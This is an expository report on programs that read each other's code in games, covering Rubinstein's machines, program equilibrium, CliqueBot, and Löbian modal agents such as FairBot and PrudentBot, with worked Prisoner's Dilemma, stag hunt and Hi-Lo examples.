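Suppose both machines are deterministic, and each correctly forecasts the other's choice and makes the best reply. If Bob's machine chooses heads, Ann's forecasts this and also chooses heads. Bob's machine forecasts that and chooses tails, which contradicts the assumption that it chose heads. Starting from tails leads to the same contradiction. At least one machine must therefore fail to forecast correctly, however much time and memory both have.

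For any particular forecaster, Bob can write a program that it fails to predict, using a diagonal argument like those of Gödel and Turing. Let F be the forecaster, a program that takes the text of Bob's program and forecasts its choice. Bob's program reconstructs its own text by quining, runs F on that text, and chooses the opposite of the forecast. F either stops and gives a wrong forecast, or never stops and gives none. Rubinstein describes a machine of this kind that no opponent ever predicts correctly.

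Randomising removes the contradiction. In the only Nash equilibrium of matching pennies, each player tosses a fair coin, so a player who has read the other's code can predict the probabilities correctly but not the result of the toss. Reflective oracles, a later device for machines that reason about each other, also randomise to avoid the contradiction.

Coordination games do not produce this contradiction. In the Hi-Lo game, if both machines forecast High, both forecasts come true, and the same holds for Low. The most obvious way for Ann's machine to forecast Bob's choice is to run his program on the text of hers, and it can then choose the same. This works against any program that stops. But if Bob's machine uses the same method, the simulations contain one another without end, like two players' reconstructions of each other's reasoning, and neither machine ever chooses.

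The outcome then depends on the default actions. Rubinstein shows this for the Battle of the Sexes, a coordination game in which each player prefers a different match, and his reasoning carries over to the Hi-Lo game. Suppose Low is the default for both players, and Ann's machine simulates Bob's and copies its choice. If Bob's machine stops, the choices match. If it never stops, Ann's doesn't either, so both players take the default and the choices still match. Ann's machine therefore makes the best reply to every possible opponent. This includes a program written to do the opposite of what Ann does, because that program has to simulate Ann's machine, the simulation never ends, and both players default to Low.

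Two such machines play Low by default and get 1 each. Low is the best reply to Low, but both would have got 2 if the default had been High. The option they match on therefore depends on the default set for machines that fail to answer, which the payoffs do not determine.

If Ann's default action is High and Bob's is Low, no program lets Ann make the best reply to every opponent. Bob can submit a program that simulates Ann's and does the opposite. Their choices then differ if Ann's machine stops, and if it doesn't, neither does Bob's, so both players get their defaults, which also differ. Rubinstein showed more generally that each player has a machine that makes the best reply to every opponent whenever the two default actions form a Nash equilibrium.

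Simulation can also succeed when one machine is much faster than the other. Howard describes a program, which he calls TAT-FOR-TAT, that simulates its opponent for up to N steps, copies the opponent's choice if it has found one by then, and otherwise defects. A slower program that recognises such an opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma does best to cooperate, because the opponent will copy whatever it does. In the Hi-Lo game, the slower program should choose High for the same reason. But no program can outrun all others, since someone can always write one with a larger N. Two equally fast simulators both run out of steps and make whatever choice they were programmed to make in that case.

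### Best replies to every opponent

Binmore's rational player has to cope with any opponent, and two economists asked whether a machine could do so. In *Some notes on Church's thesis and the theory of games* (1990), Luca Anderlini gives Turing machines all the relevant information about a game and requires them to play. He proves that no machine always chooses the correct strategy given its opponent's choice. A similar result holds even if all the opponents are machines that optimise. He traces the difficulty to the impossibility of always deciding whether a player is rational. This matters for Binmore's bridge player, who must recognise bad play before exploiting it.

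Canning (1992), in *Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium*, obtained a more positive result by restricting the games as well as the opponents. In his model, two agents use computable algorithms that are common knowledge between them. He shows that an agent can act rationally if the game belongs to a natural class of solvable games and the opponent also uses a rational algorithm. The outcome is then a Nash equilibrium. Rational play is also possible on many other domains (a domain is a set of games together with a set of opposing algorithms), but each domain he considers requires its own solution algorithm.

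The Hi-Lo game illustrates why rationality might depend on the domain. In a population where everyone's algorithm makes the same choice, making that choice is rational, even if it is Low. But if a member of a population that chooses High meets a member of one that chooses Low, both get nothing, although each uses an algorithm that is rational in its own population.

In repeated games, the difficulty can arise even when only one player has to predict the other. Nachbar and Zame show in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games* that some computable strategies have no computable best reply. A machine facing such a strategy cannot compute a best reply even if it knows the opponent's complete program.

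These theorems set a very high standard. A machine fails it if it makes the best reply to a million opponents but not to one contrived program. Rubinstein doubts that the theorems explain much about the limits of rationality, and thinks the interesting difficulties come from ordinary limits on a machine's time, its size and what it can observe. Canning's point is more relevant to coordination, because two partners don't need to do well against everyone. They need algorithms that suit each other, and rationality alone doesn't determine which ones they should use. Barasz and colleagues later met similar obstacles when they looked for an optimal modal agent, one whose choice depends only on what is provable about its opponent.

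### Beliefs about beliefs

Diagonal arguments also apply to players who aren't machines. The game theorist Adam Brandenburger and the logician H. Jerome Keisler noticed that talk of what Ann believes about Bob's beliefs about her involves a kind of self-reference, and asked whether it leads to an impossibility result. Brandenburger and Keisler (2006), in *An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games*, found that the following situation is impossible:

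*Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong.*

In their sense, to assume something is to believe it and to believe nothing that does not follow from it. "Bob's assumption" is therefore a single statement that sums up everything he believes about Ann. The contradiction appears when one asks whether Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong, given that her beliefs are consistent and she knows what they are.

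1. Suppose she does. She thinks Bob's assumption is "Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong". She knows that she does believe this, so by her lights his assumption is right. This contradicts the supposition.
2. Suppose she does not. She still thinks Bob's assumption is "Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong". She knows that she doesn't believe this, so by her lights his assumption is wrong. She therefore believes that it is wrong, which again contradicts the supposition.

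The theorem behind the paradox concerns belief models, which list each player's possible states and specify, for each state, which of the other player's states that player considers possible. Ideally, a model is complete, meaning that whenever a statement about Ann is true in at least one of her states, Bob has a state in which he assumes it, and the same holds with the players exchanged. Brandenburger and Keisler prove that no model is complete if the statements may use the full language a theorist uses to describe the model, including the players' beliefs. Every model then has a hole, their term for a statement that the players can think about but cannot assume. The reason resembles Rubinstein's reason for rejecting a collection that includes every type, and Brandenburger and Keisler compare their theorem to Russell's paradox about the set of all sets that are not members of themselves.

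The theorem rules out a universal model, one with room for every assumption that players could describe about each other. It therefore limits Binmore's ambition, if coping with unfamiliar opponents means having a place in advance for every hypothesis about them. Players can still have beliefs about each other's beliefs, and can all believe in each other's rationality. For example, a model of the Hi-Lo game can have two states for each player. A player in the first state chooses High and assumes that the partner is also in the first state, while a player in the second chooses Low and assumes that the partner is also in the second. Every player in this model is rational and believes that the partner is too, at every level. The model has many holes, but they don't prevent the players from coordinating, though the model doesn't determine whether they will choose High or Low.

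### A program that recognises its own copies

Two programs that simulate each other never finish, so a program that must decide needs another way to use its opponent's code. The economist R. Preston McAfee found one in an unpublished 1984 paper, and Howard found it independently. The program compares its opponent's text with its own, cooperates if they are identical, and otherwise defects. Howard called this strategy MIRROR, and Barasz and colleagues call it CliqueBot. It always stops, because comparing two texts takes a fixed number of steps and does not require running either program.

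The program gets access to its own text by quining. Howard first writes the program in English, as instructions for checking that the other algorithm consists of a certain text followed by the same text in quotation marks. Howard then writes it in 37 lines of BASIC.

He tests the strategy in an imaginary Prisoner's Dilemma tournament with five copies of MIRROR and five programs that always defect. Each program plays every other program once. A defector scores 9, one point from each of its nine opponents, which all defect against it. A MIRROR program scores 2 against each of the four other copies and 1 against each of the five defectors, for a total of 13. If everyone used MIRROR, all would cooperate, and a small group of other programs could not do better by invading.

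Howard regards this as a precise version of the symmetry argument, in which similar reasoners cooperate because they will choose alike. Rubinstein explains that "I cooperate if and only if my opponent is like me" can be an algorithm, because a machine can check whether two programs have the same code. "I cooperate if and only if my opponent cooperates" is not yet an algorithm, since it doesn't determine what two players who both follow it will do.

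Binmore, who had first proposed exchanging code, continued to regard cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as irrational. The disagreement is about whether a player chooses an action or a program. A player who could change only the final action, after the opponent's program had responded, would gain by defecting, but a player who chooses a program cannot change the action separately. A program that defects against MIRROR has a different text, and MIRROR responds to the text.

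Another objection is that two copies of a program are one individual, so there is no game between them. Howard replies that a program could compare only the part of the code that handles the Prisoner's Dilemma, so two programs could differ in everything else and still cooperate. He adds that one can write two programs, P and Q, each of which recognises the other but not itself.

### Program equilibrium

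Moshe Tennenholtz, a computer scientist at the Technion in Israel, treated the choice of a program as a game in itself. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) had in mind software that acts for people on the internet, such as the agents that bid for users on eBay. He credits John von Neumann with the underlying observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

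Each player submits a program to a computer, which runs them all. Each program can read the text of the others, and it outputs an action or a probability for each action. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players choose programs, meaning that no player could raise their own expected payoff by submitting a different program. Tennenholtz uses a programming language without loops, so that every program stops.

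In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the players are in a program equilibrium when both submit the program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. Each player earns 2. If Ann submits any other program, the texts differ and Bob's program defects, so Ann gets at most 1. Tennenholtz then extends the idea to other games in a folk theorem, named after a similar result about repeated games.

Tennenholtz's theorem depends on each player's threat point, which is the lowest payoff the others can force on that player if the player makes the best reply to whatever they do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it is 1, because a player whose opponent defects can still get 1 by defecting too. The theorem states that a combination of payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium exactly when the players can produce it by some choice of actions, or of probabilities for those actions, and no player gets less than their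 threat point.

1. Choose the behaviour that is to result, with each player receiving at least their threat point.
2. Write one program that contains each player's part in this behaviour. For every player, include the strategies with which the others can hold that player to the threat point.
3. Have the program compare its text with those of the other players. If they are all identical, it plays its own part. If one player's text differs, it plays its part in punishing that player.
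4. Let everyone submit this program. A player who submits something else gets no more than the threat point, and so gains nothing.

In a two-player game, neither player can receive less than their threat point in equilibrium. Each has a strategy that guarantees at least that payoff whatever the other does, and can submit a program that plays it without reading the opponent's code.

In repeated games, players support such outcomes by threatening to punish each other in later rounds. Here the game is played only once, and the punishment happens in the same round as the deviation. Because Tennenholtz's programs randomise separately, they can't produce outcomes that need a shared coin toss. In the Battle of the Sexes, for example, the players get 2 and 1 if they match on one option, and 1 and 2 if they match on the other. If they could use a shared coin to choose the option, they would average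 1.5 each.

The theorem allows very unequal outcomes. Suppose Ann's program always cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and Bob's cooperates with probability 1/2. Ann then averages 1 and Bob 2.5. Ann is no worse off than at her threat point, so this is also a program equilibrium if the programs are written to punish any change.

Program equilibrium makes the selection problem worse in the Hi-Lo game. Bob can choose High with probability 1/3, which holds Ann to 2/3, her payoff in the equilibrium where both players randomise. So by the folk theorem, every payoff from 2/3 to 2 is possible in a program equilibrium, whereas the ordinary game has only three equilibrium payoffs. In one program equilibrium, both players submit a program that chooses Low against a copy of itself and punishes any other program.

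The players also have to submit the same text, which is itself a coordination problem. It may be worth solving in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player has a reason to break an agreement to cooperate but not an agreement to submit a particular program. In the Hi-Lo game, two people who can agree on a program could instead agree to choose High. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, make the related criticism that program equilibrium assumes the people submitting the programs are rational and doesn't address how an agent should itself reason or learn.

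### Copies that differ in notation

CliqueBot cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so players who have agreed to use it can still fail to cooperate. If Bob's version has one extra space, which makes no difference to how it runs, both programs find that the texts differ and defect, and Ann and Bob each get 1 instead of 2. Howard noticed that extra spaces would divide his MIRROR programs into groups that cooperate only among themselves. Barasz and colleagues give the example of two CliqueBots that defect against each other because they use different systems of code numbers.

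Conitzer and Oesterheld describe two charitable funds that each let an AI system allocate their money. Both funds would gain by giving to a shared cause, but their programs may contain code specific to each fund's own causes, so exact matching would never lead them to cooperate. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) report in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* that LaVictoire and colleagues judged exact matching too fragile for practical use.

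A programmer could add a list of other texts to cooperate with, after checking that each of those programs would cooperate in return. Barasz and colleagues object that the programmer then does all the reasoning beforehand, and the program can't cooperate with a suitable partner that isn't on the list. Nakayama's *Kinship-Recognition and Self-Sacrifice in Prisoners' Dilemma* widens the test to recognise similar programs as well as exact copies. This admits more partners, but someone still has to define in advance which programs count as similar.

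It would be better to check whether two programs behave the same way, whatever their wording. No program can do this for every pair, because it could then also determine whether any given program ever stops, which Turing proved impossible. But CliqueBot only has to predict what one opponent will do in one game, and in many cases there is a proof of that, however the opponent's author has spaced the text.

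## 2010–2014: agents that cooperate when they can prove the other will

In *AI cooperation in practice* (2010), Vladimir Slepnev, who wrote on the discussion forum LessWrong as cousin_it, posed two puzzles about programs that predict behaviour by searching for proofs. In the first puzzle, a program has access to its own code and checks every proof up to an enormous length. It returns 1 if it finds a proof that it returns 1, and otherwise returns 0. In the second puzzle, two such programs each have access to both programs' code. Each returns 1 if it finds a proof that both return the same value, and otherwise returns 0. If 1 means "cooperate" and 0 means "defect", the two programs are playing the Prisoner's Dilemma.

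Slepnev thought the answer was 1 in both cases, but warned that he had studied the subject for only four days. One reader objected that the first program, to determine whether it will return 1, must already have determined whether it will return 1, and so on until it gives up and returns 0. That would happen if the program ran itself, but it only checks complete candidate proofs one at a time. By Löb's theorem, one of them proves that the program returns 1, provided the length limit is high enough.

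Slepnev began to turn the idea into a paper. In draft sections he posted as *Loebian cooperation version 2* (2012), he described a class of programs in which any two members cooperate, even if their code looks nothing alike. A program belongs to the class if it never cooperates with a program that defects against it, and if a short proof shows that it cooperates whenever it can prove that its choice and its opponent's will match. Any two members are also in a program equilibrium, because a player could gain only by defecting against a program that still cooperated, which the first condition rules out. The draft relied on a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which Slepnev stated but did not prove.

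The draft remained unpublished. In April 2013, Mihaly Barasz, Paul Christiano, Benja Fallenstein, Marcello Herreshoff, Patrick LaVictoire and Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the idea further at a Machine Intelligence Research Institute workshop in Berkeley. In the resulting paper, dated January 2014, they credit the central theorem to Slepnev and reproduce his proof with his permission. They also moved the argument from programs with a limit on proof length to idealised agents, which let them use provability logic.

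### FairBot

FairBot cooperates with an opponent exactly when Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot. Otherwise it defects. If what PA proves about these programs is true, FairBot cannot be exploited, because it cooperates only when PA proves that its opponent does too.

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, which cooperates with everyone, and defects against DefectBot. It also cooperates with a copy of itself, though this is less obvious. Let φ be the sentence "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". From FairBot's definition, PA proves that if φ has a proof, FairBot finds it and cooperates, so PA ⊢ □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, PA ⊢ φ, so the two copies cooperate.

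This proof is short because "I cooperate with my opponent" and "my opponent cooperates with me" are the same sentence when the players are identical. Barasz and colleagues regard that as an accident and give another proof for two FairBots with different code. Let A be "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and B be "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1". PA proves each of the following lines.

1. □A → B, and □B → A. Each FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that the other does.
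2. (□A and □B) → (A and B). This combines the two halves of line 1.
3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B). A proof that both cooperate contains a proof that each does.
4. □(A and B) → (A and B). This follows from lines 3 and 2.
5. A and B. Löb's theorem turns line 4 into this conclusion.

*Math for AI safety*, Levine's (2026) survey for mathematicians, starts directly from the joint sentence "both FairBots cooperate". Levine finds this result deeply surprising, because each program depends on a proof about the other, which seems to leave nowhere to start constructing one. Löb's theorem shows that the proof exists, so no one has to trace what one program proves about what the other proves.

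Two FairBots can therefore cooperate when their authors used different programming languages or different code numbers, whereas two CliqueBots would defect. FairBots can cooperate even if they search for proofs in different formal systems. For example, one could use PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent, and the other PA with the added axiom that PA is inconsistent. These systems contradict each other, but both contain PA, which is all that the five lines above require.

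### Why the FairBots do not defect

The two FairBots cooperate because, as the argument above shows, PA contains a proof that they do. Mutual defection looks just as consistent. If PA contained no such proof, neither FairBot would find one, so both would defect, and each would be right not to cooperate with the other.

The same argument does not show that the FairBots defect. Löb's theorem would require PA to prove that if there is a proof that the FairBots defect, then they defect. But FairBot defects when there is no proof of cooperation, and a proof that the FairBots defect rules out a proof that they cooperate only if PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove.

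The two outcomes are not symmetric because FairBot needs a proof to cooperate but not to defect. One could instead write an agent that defects exactly when it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Two such agents defect against each other, by the same five lines with "defects" in place of "cooperates".

The order of a search can matter in the same way. Slepnev's write-up of his proofs describes a program that looks for a proof that it returns 1, then 2, then 3. It returns the first value for which it finds a proof, or 0 if it finds none. The program returns 1 because it searches for that proof first. A proof for any of the three values seems enough to make the program return that value, and a reader asked why the argument for 1 doesn't work equally well for 2. A proof that the program returns 2 would make it do so only if the search for 1 had already failed, and PA cannot prove that this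 search fails.

So these agents settle on one outcome, which Ann and Bob could not do knowing only that they were both rational. But which outcome they reach depends on the design of their searches as well as on the payoffs.

### PrudentBot

FairBot gets 2 by cooperating with CooperateBot and could get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues use a deliberately silly example to answer those who would call cooperation the decent choice here. You have a cold and are deciding whether to go out, where you would infect your friends, or stay at home, which you would prefer. The virus could mutate and put you in hospital, where it might start an outbreak, but viruses almost never do this. Formally, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which going out counts as cooperating and the virus plays CooperateBot, but nobody would infect their friends to repay a virus for not mutating. LaVictoire, who announced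 the paper on LessWrong, made the same point about making concessions to rocks that happened not to fall on you. He added that if you care about what happens to the other party, the payoffs are different and the game may not be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

PrudentBot is an agent that avoids this loss. It cooperates with an opponent exactly when both of these conditions hold:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
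- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

PA+1 is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. PA+2 adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. The condition about DefectBot makes PrudentBot defect against opponents that always cooperate, such as CooperateBot. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, and it is unexploitable for the same reason as FairBot.

PrudentBot needs a stronger system than PA to check that its opponent defects against DefectBot. FairBot, for example, defects against DefectBot because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA cannot prove that no such proof exists, because it would then prove its own consistency, but PA+1 can. If PrudentBot ran both checks in PA, it would never find a proof that FairBot or a copy of itself defects against DefectBot, so it would defect against both.

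Running both checks in PA+1 would not help. PrudentBot would then defect against DefectBot only because PA+1 does not prove that DefectBot cooperates. Showing this requires the consistency of PA+1, which PA+1 cannot prove, so PA+1 would be too weak for the check. The check on DefectBot must use a stronger system than the search for cooperation. Barasz and colleagues note that a system much higher in the series would also work and would let PrudentBot cooperate with more opponents at no extra risk.

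LaVictoire had earlier proposed an agent called Masquerade that did almost everything PrudentBot does but failed to cooperate with the original FairBot. The group found PrudentBot only after Barasz and Herreshoff had written a program that computes how such agents play against each other.

### Modal agents

That program can work without searching for proofs because FairBot and PrudentBot belong to a class whose behaviour provability logic describes completely. Write [X(Y)] for "X cooperates with Y". The definitions of the two agents then become:

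- FairBot: [FB(X)] ↔ □[X(FB)]
- PrudentBot: [PB(X)] ↔ □[X(PB)] ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬[X(DB)])

The last part of PrudentBot's formula expresses a proof in PA+1 as a proof in PA of "if PA is consistent, then X defects against DefectBot".

A modal agent chooses by a formula like these, which depends only on what is provable about its opponent's choices. The formula may mention what the opponent does against the agent itself and against a fixed list of simpler modal agents, but each such statement must be inside a box. An agent's rank is the number of layers of simpler agents its definition needs. FairBot has rank 0 because its definition mentions no other agent, and PrudentBot has rank 1 because its definition mentions DefectBot. The ranks prevent an endless chain of definitions, each referring to the next.

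When two modal agents meet, each choice is defined in terms of the other, always inside boxes, so the fixed-point theorem of de Jongh and Sambin applies. In symbols, if p occurs only inside boxes in a modal formula φ(p, q₁, …, qₙ), there is a formula ψ(q₁, …, qₙ) such that

GL ⊢ ψ ↔ φ(ψ, q₁, …, qₙ).

By the uniqueness theorem, any two solutions are provably equivalent. This covers every sentence of arithmetic that PA proves to satisfy the definition, including the sentence that describes what an agent actually does. So if the formulas of two modal agents have the solution "both cooperate", the agents cooperate, whatever else their code contains.

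The boxes are essential because without them, strategies that depend on each other's output often have several solutions or none. Barasz and colleagues point out this problem in an earlier approach by van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge. The rule "cooperate if and only if the other cooperates" has two solutions when both players follow it. Another rule, proposed by a LessWrong reader, is "cooperate if and only if our choices match". It has no solution against DefectBot, because the choices match only if the player defects, and the rule then requires it to cooperate. Slepnev's programs instead require a proof that the choices match, and this version always has exactly one solution.

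A modal agent makes the same choice against any two behaviourally equivalent opponents, however different their code is. Two agents are behaviourally equivalent if PA proves that they make the same choice against every opponent. CliqueBot is not a modal agent, because it cooperates with an exact copy of itself but defects against a copy whose code has an extra space.

Barasz and colleagues also asked whether PrudentBot needs to examine what its opponent does against DefectBot. They proved that any rank-0 agent, meaning one that considers only how its opponent treats it, cooperates with CooperateBot if it provably cooperates with FairBot. If PA proves that the agent cooperates with FairBot, it also proves that FairBot cooperates in return. The agent then has a proof that its opponent cooperates, as it would against CooperateBot. To tell the two apart, an agent must consider what its opponent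 does in some other match.

### Working out a match world by world

Logicians evaluate formulas of GL on structures of "worlds", and a simple chain of worlds 0, 1, 2, … is enough for a match between modal agents. The worlds are only a device for calculation, which follows three rules.

- □φ holds at world n if φ holds at every earlier world.
- "PA+1 proves φ" holds at world n if φ holds at every earlier world except world 0. For PA+2, one ignores worlds 0 and 1, and so on.
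- The value that finally persists is the real outcome.

No world comes before world 0, so □φ holds there for every φ, even a contradiction. World 0 represents the possibility that PA is inconsistent, which PA cannot rule out. Ignoring world 0 amounts to assuming that PA is consistent.

Every choice depends only on choices at earlier worlds, so one can fill in the table from left to right, and there is exactly one solution. Once □φ fails at some world, φ has failed at an earlier one, so □φ fails at every later world too. Each box can therefore change its value at most once, and since a formula has only finitely many boxes, the values eventually stop changing.

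In the following table, C stands for cooperation and D for defection.

| World | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Real outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot 1 against FairBot 2 | C | C | C | C | C |
| FairBot 2 against FairBot 1 | C | C | C | C | C |
| FairBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D | D |

At world 0, everything is provable, so each FairBot has a "proof" that the other cooperates, and both cooperate. At world 1, both have cooperated at the only earlier world, so they cooperate again, and the pattern continues. Löb's theorem favours cooperation here because a FairBot defects only if the other defected at an earlier world, and neither does so at world 0. Against DefectBot, FairBot cooperates only at world 0, because from world 1 on there is an earlier world at which DefectBot defected.

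To calculate PrudentBot's choice against itself, one first needs its choice against DefectBot.

| World | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Real outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrudentBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D | D |
| PA+1 proves that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| PA proves that PrudentBot cooperates with PrudentBot | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| PrudentBot against PrudentBot | C | C | C | C | C |

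PrudentBot cooperates with DefectBot only at world 0, which the rule for PA+1 excludes. The check on DefectBot therefore succeeds at every world, and the rest of the calculation is the same as for FairBot. If the check used PA instead, world 0 would count, so the second row would read "no" from world 1 on, and PrudentBot would defect against itself at those worlds.

CooperateBot cooperates with everyone at every world, so the proof that it cooperates with PrudentBot is always available.

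| World | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Real outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PA proves that CooperateBot cooperates with PrudentBot | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| PA+1 proves that CooperateBot defects against DefectBot | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | C | C | D | D | D |

At world 1, the only earlier world is 0, which doesn't count for provability in PA+1, so the false statement that CooperateBot defects against DefectBot still counts as provable. At world 2, world 1 does count, and CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot there, so the statement is no longer provable. PrudentBot therefore defects from world 2 on.

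The world from which a value persists determines which system can prove it. PA proves statements that hold at every world, PA+1 those that hold from world 1 on, and PA+2 those that hold from world 2 on. This agrees with Barasz and colleagues' finding that PA+2 proves that PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot. All these systems are true of the whole numbers, so the value that persists is the real outcome.

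The same method shows that Slepnev's program from 2010 behaves like FairBot, although it looks for a proof that its choice matches its opponent's. Suppose the opponent first defects at world 5. Both cooperated at every earlier world, so the program still cooperates at world 5, and the choices differ there. From world 6 on, it has no proof that they match, so it defects. FairBot makes the same choices. *Is there only one FairBot?* notes that a later definition by James Payor is also equivalent, and suggests that every unexploitable rank-0 agent that cooperates with itself may be FairBot in another form.

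According to *A primer on provability logic*, deciding whether GL proves a long formula can take a very long time, but Barasz and Herreshoff's program was fast enough to verify all the examples in the paper. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) report in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that Berns's ModalAgents library formalises these agents in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

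### No agent is best against everyone

PrudentBot does better than FairBot against CooperateBot and equally well against FairBot, DefectBot and itself. Barasz and colleagues found several reasons why it is hard to define "best" in a useful way, so it is hard to say whether PrudentBot is the best possible agent, or even the best modal agent.

For any program, someone can write an opponent that cooperates with everyone except that program, so no program can do at least as well as every other program against every opponent. The same problem arises among modal agents. If two modal agents behave differently towards some modal agent, there is another that cooperates with the first and defects against the second. TrollBot, for example, cooperates with an opponent exactly when PA proves that the opponent cooperates with DefectBot. CooperateBot gets 2 against TrollBot. FairBot and PrudentBot defect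 against DefectBot, so TrollBot defects against them and they get 1.

An advocate of PrudentBot could reply that such punishment is arbitrary, and that an agent should be judged only on whether it makes the right choice against its current opponent. But modal agents can fail by this standard too. JustBot cooperates with an opponent exactly when PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot. A program that cooperates with FairBot's exact text and defects against everything else can therefore exploit JustBot and get a payoff of 3. No modal agent can do this, because JustBot makes the same choice as FairBot against every opponent, and so a modal agent has to treat the two alike.

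Another limit appears with WaitFairBot, which has one version for each whole number K. Version K cooperates exactly when PA+K is consistent and proves that the opponent cooperates with WaitFairBot. PA+K is consistent, but the consistency condition holds only from world K + 1 on, so up to world K WaitFairBot defects against everyone, as DefectBot does.

Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot from some world on will end in mutual defection with a WaitFairBot whose K is beyond that world. The agent makes the same choices against both opponents up to world K, so it defects against WaitFairBot at world K. PA+K ignores only the worlds before K, so this defection prevents WaitFairBot from proving that the agent cooperates. CooperateBot would have scored 2 against the same opponent. A version of FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+(K + 1) would also reach mutual cooperation with this WaitFairBot,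 but would end in mutual defection with one that has a larger K. Any one modal agent uses only a finite part of the series of formal systems, and there are always opponents that use systems outside that part.

A reader of LaVictoire's announcement described a series of opponents in which PrudentBot's defection against the first, CooperateBot, leads to much worse results against the rest. Each later member simulates its opponent against the previous member and copies what the opponent does there. PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot and gets 3. The next member copies this defection, so both defect and PrudentBot gets 1, and the same happens with every later member. FairBot cooperates with the whole series and gets 2 each time. The better choice between PrudentBot and FairBot therefore depends on which opponents one expects to meet.

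Barasz and colleagues think PrudentBot is good enough in practice. They argue that an agent can expect to meet opponents that don't predict others' behaviour, such as CooperateBot and DefectBot, and opponents that predict it for sensible reasons, such as FairBot, while TrollBot and JustBot are unlikely to arise naturally. They admit they have no formal version of this argument, and they leave open whether some other definition of the best modal agent might work. LaVictoire suggested allowing agents to reason about all possible opponents at once, which modal formulas cannot express. For example, an agent could cooperate if it found proofs that its opponent is unexploitable and cooperates with it.

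Cooperation can still be stable without a best agent. In the game where each player submits a modal agent, if one submits FairBot and the other PrudentBot, the agents cooperate and both players get 2. According to *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma*, this is a strong Nash equilibrium, meaning the players cannot gain by switching agents, either separately or together. The ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma has no such equilibrium, because two players who both defect would gain by switching to cooperation together.

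### What this means for rational players

Barasz and colleagues ask whether their results mean that sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, and answer, "In a word, no, not yet." Their agents receive each other's code with perfect reliability, and even versions with a limit on proof length might need impossibly long calculations. People are sometimes impressively good at reading one another, but they do it in a way that is very different from how modal agents work. Governments and companies may be somewhat closer to the model, since game theory has worked better for them than for individuals, but the paper does not consider it straightforward to apply the theorems to them. It claims only to have shown that this kind of cooperation is possible.

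The result improves on the symmetry argument, in which each perfect reasoner assumes that the other will reach the same answer. FairBot does not need that assumption, because it can examine an opponent that differs from it, try to prove that the opponent will cooperate, and defect if it finds no proof. The agents also do not need to agree on a common text beforehand, as CliqueBots do. But FairBot's rule specifies cooperation as the outcome to prove. That choice is easy in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual cooperation is the only outcome that both players would want to secure together. The paper left open what such agents should do in a coordination game, where there may be several such outcomes.

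## 2014 onwards: which outcome proof-searching agents reach in coordination games

Barasz and colleagues listed this question among their open problems. They observed that agents built like FairBot and PrudentBot turn every finite game into a coordination or bargaining game, but don't help settle it. A FairBot-like agent has a target outcome. It does its part in that outcome if it finds a proof that its partner will do the same, and otherwise takes its default action. When a game has several suitable targets, the agents' programmers must choose the same one, so they face a coordination game themselves.

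Four small cases show what happens when they do and when they don't. The calculations in these cases and their variations are original to this report. They use the chain of worlds, in which every statement counts as provable at world 0 and the value that persists is the real outcome.

### Stag hunt: hunting stag only with a proof

Suppose Ann's agent hunts stag if PA proves that Bob's agent hunts stag, and otherwise hunts hare. Suppose Bob's agent follows the same rule with the roles swapped. Let a be "Ann's agent hunts stag" and b be "Bob's agent hunts stag". Then a ↔ □b and b ↔ □a. These are the equations for two FairBots, with hunting stag in place of cooperating, so by Löb's theorem both agents hunt stag and get 4 each.

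An ordinary hunter should hunt stag only if the partner is more than 75 per cent likely to do so. Ann's agent doesn't need to estimate this probability. As long as what PA proves is true, the agent gets 4 whenever it hunts stag and 3 whenever it hunts hare, so it never does worse than a hunter who always hunts hare, whoever the partner is.

### Hi-Lo: playing High unless there is a proof of Low

In the Hi-Lo game, suppose each agent plays High unless it proves that its partner plays Low. This rule looks sensible because the agent gives up the better option only when it is certain that High would fail. It plays High against a program that always plays High and Low against one that always plays Low, which is the best reply in each case.

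Against a copy of itself, however, it plays Low. Let a be "Ann's agent plays Low" and b be "Bob's agent plays Low". The equations are again a ↔ □b and b ↔ □a, so by Löb's theorem both agents play Low and get 1 each instead of 2. Both play Low at world 0, where everything is provable. At each later world, both have played Low at every earlier one, so □a and □b hold and both play Low again.

Proof-searching agents take the action that is not their default because their searches succeed, whereas Rubinstein's machines take their default actions because their simulations of each other never finish. A designer can therefore get proof-searching agents to play High by making High the action that requires a proof. For example, two agents that play Low unless they prove that the partner plays High will both play High.

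The two agents that play Low are not in a program equilibrium, although Low-Low is a Nash equilibrium of the ordinary game. If Ann replaces her agent with a program that always plays High, Bob's agent finds no proof that she plays Low, so it plays High too, and both get 2. But Ann needs to know Bob's rule to be sure of this, because her replacement gets nothing if his program always plays Low.

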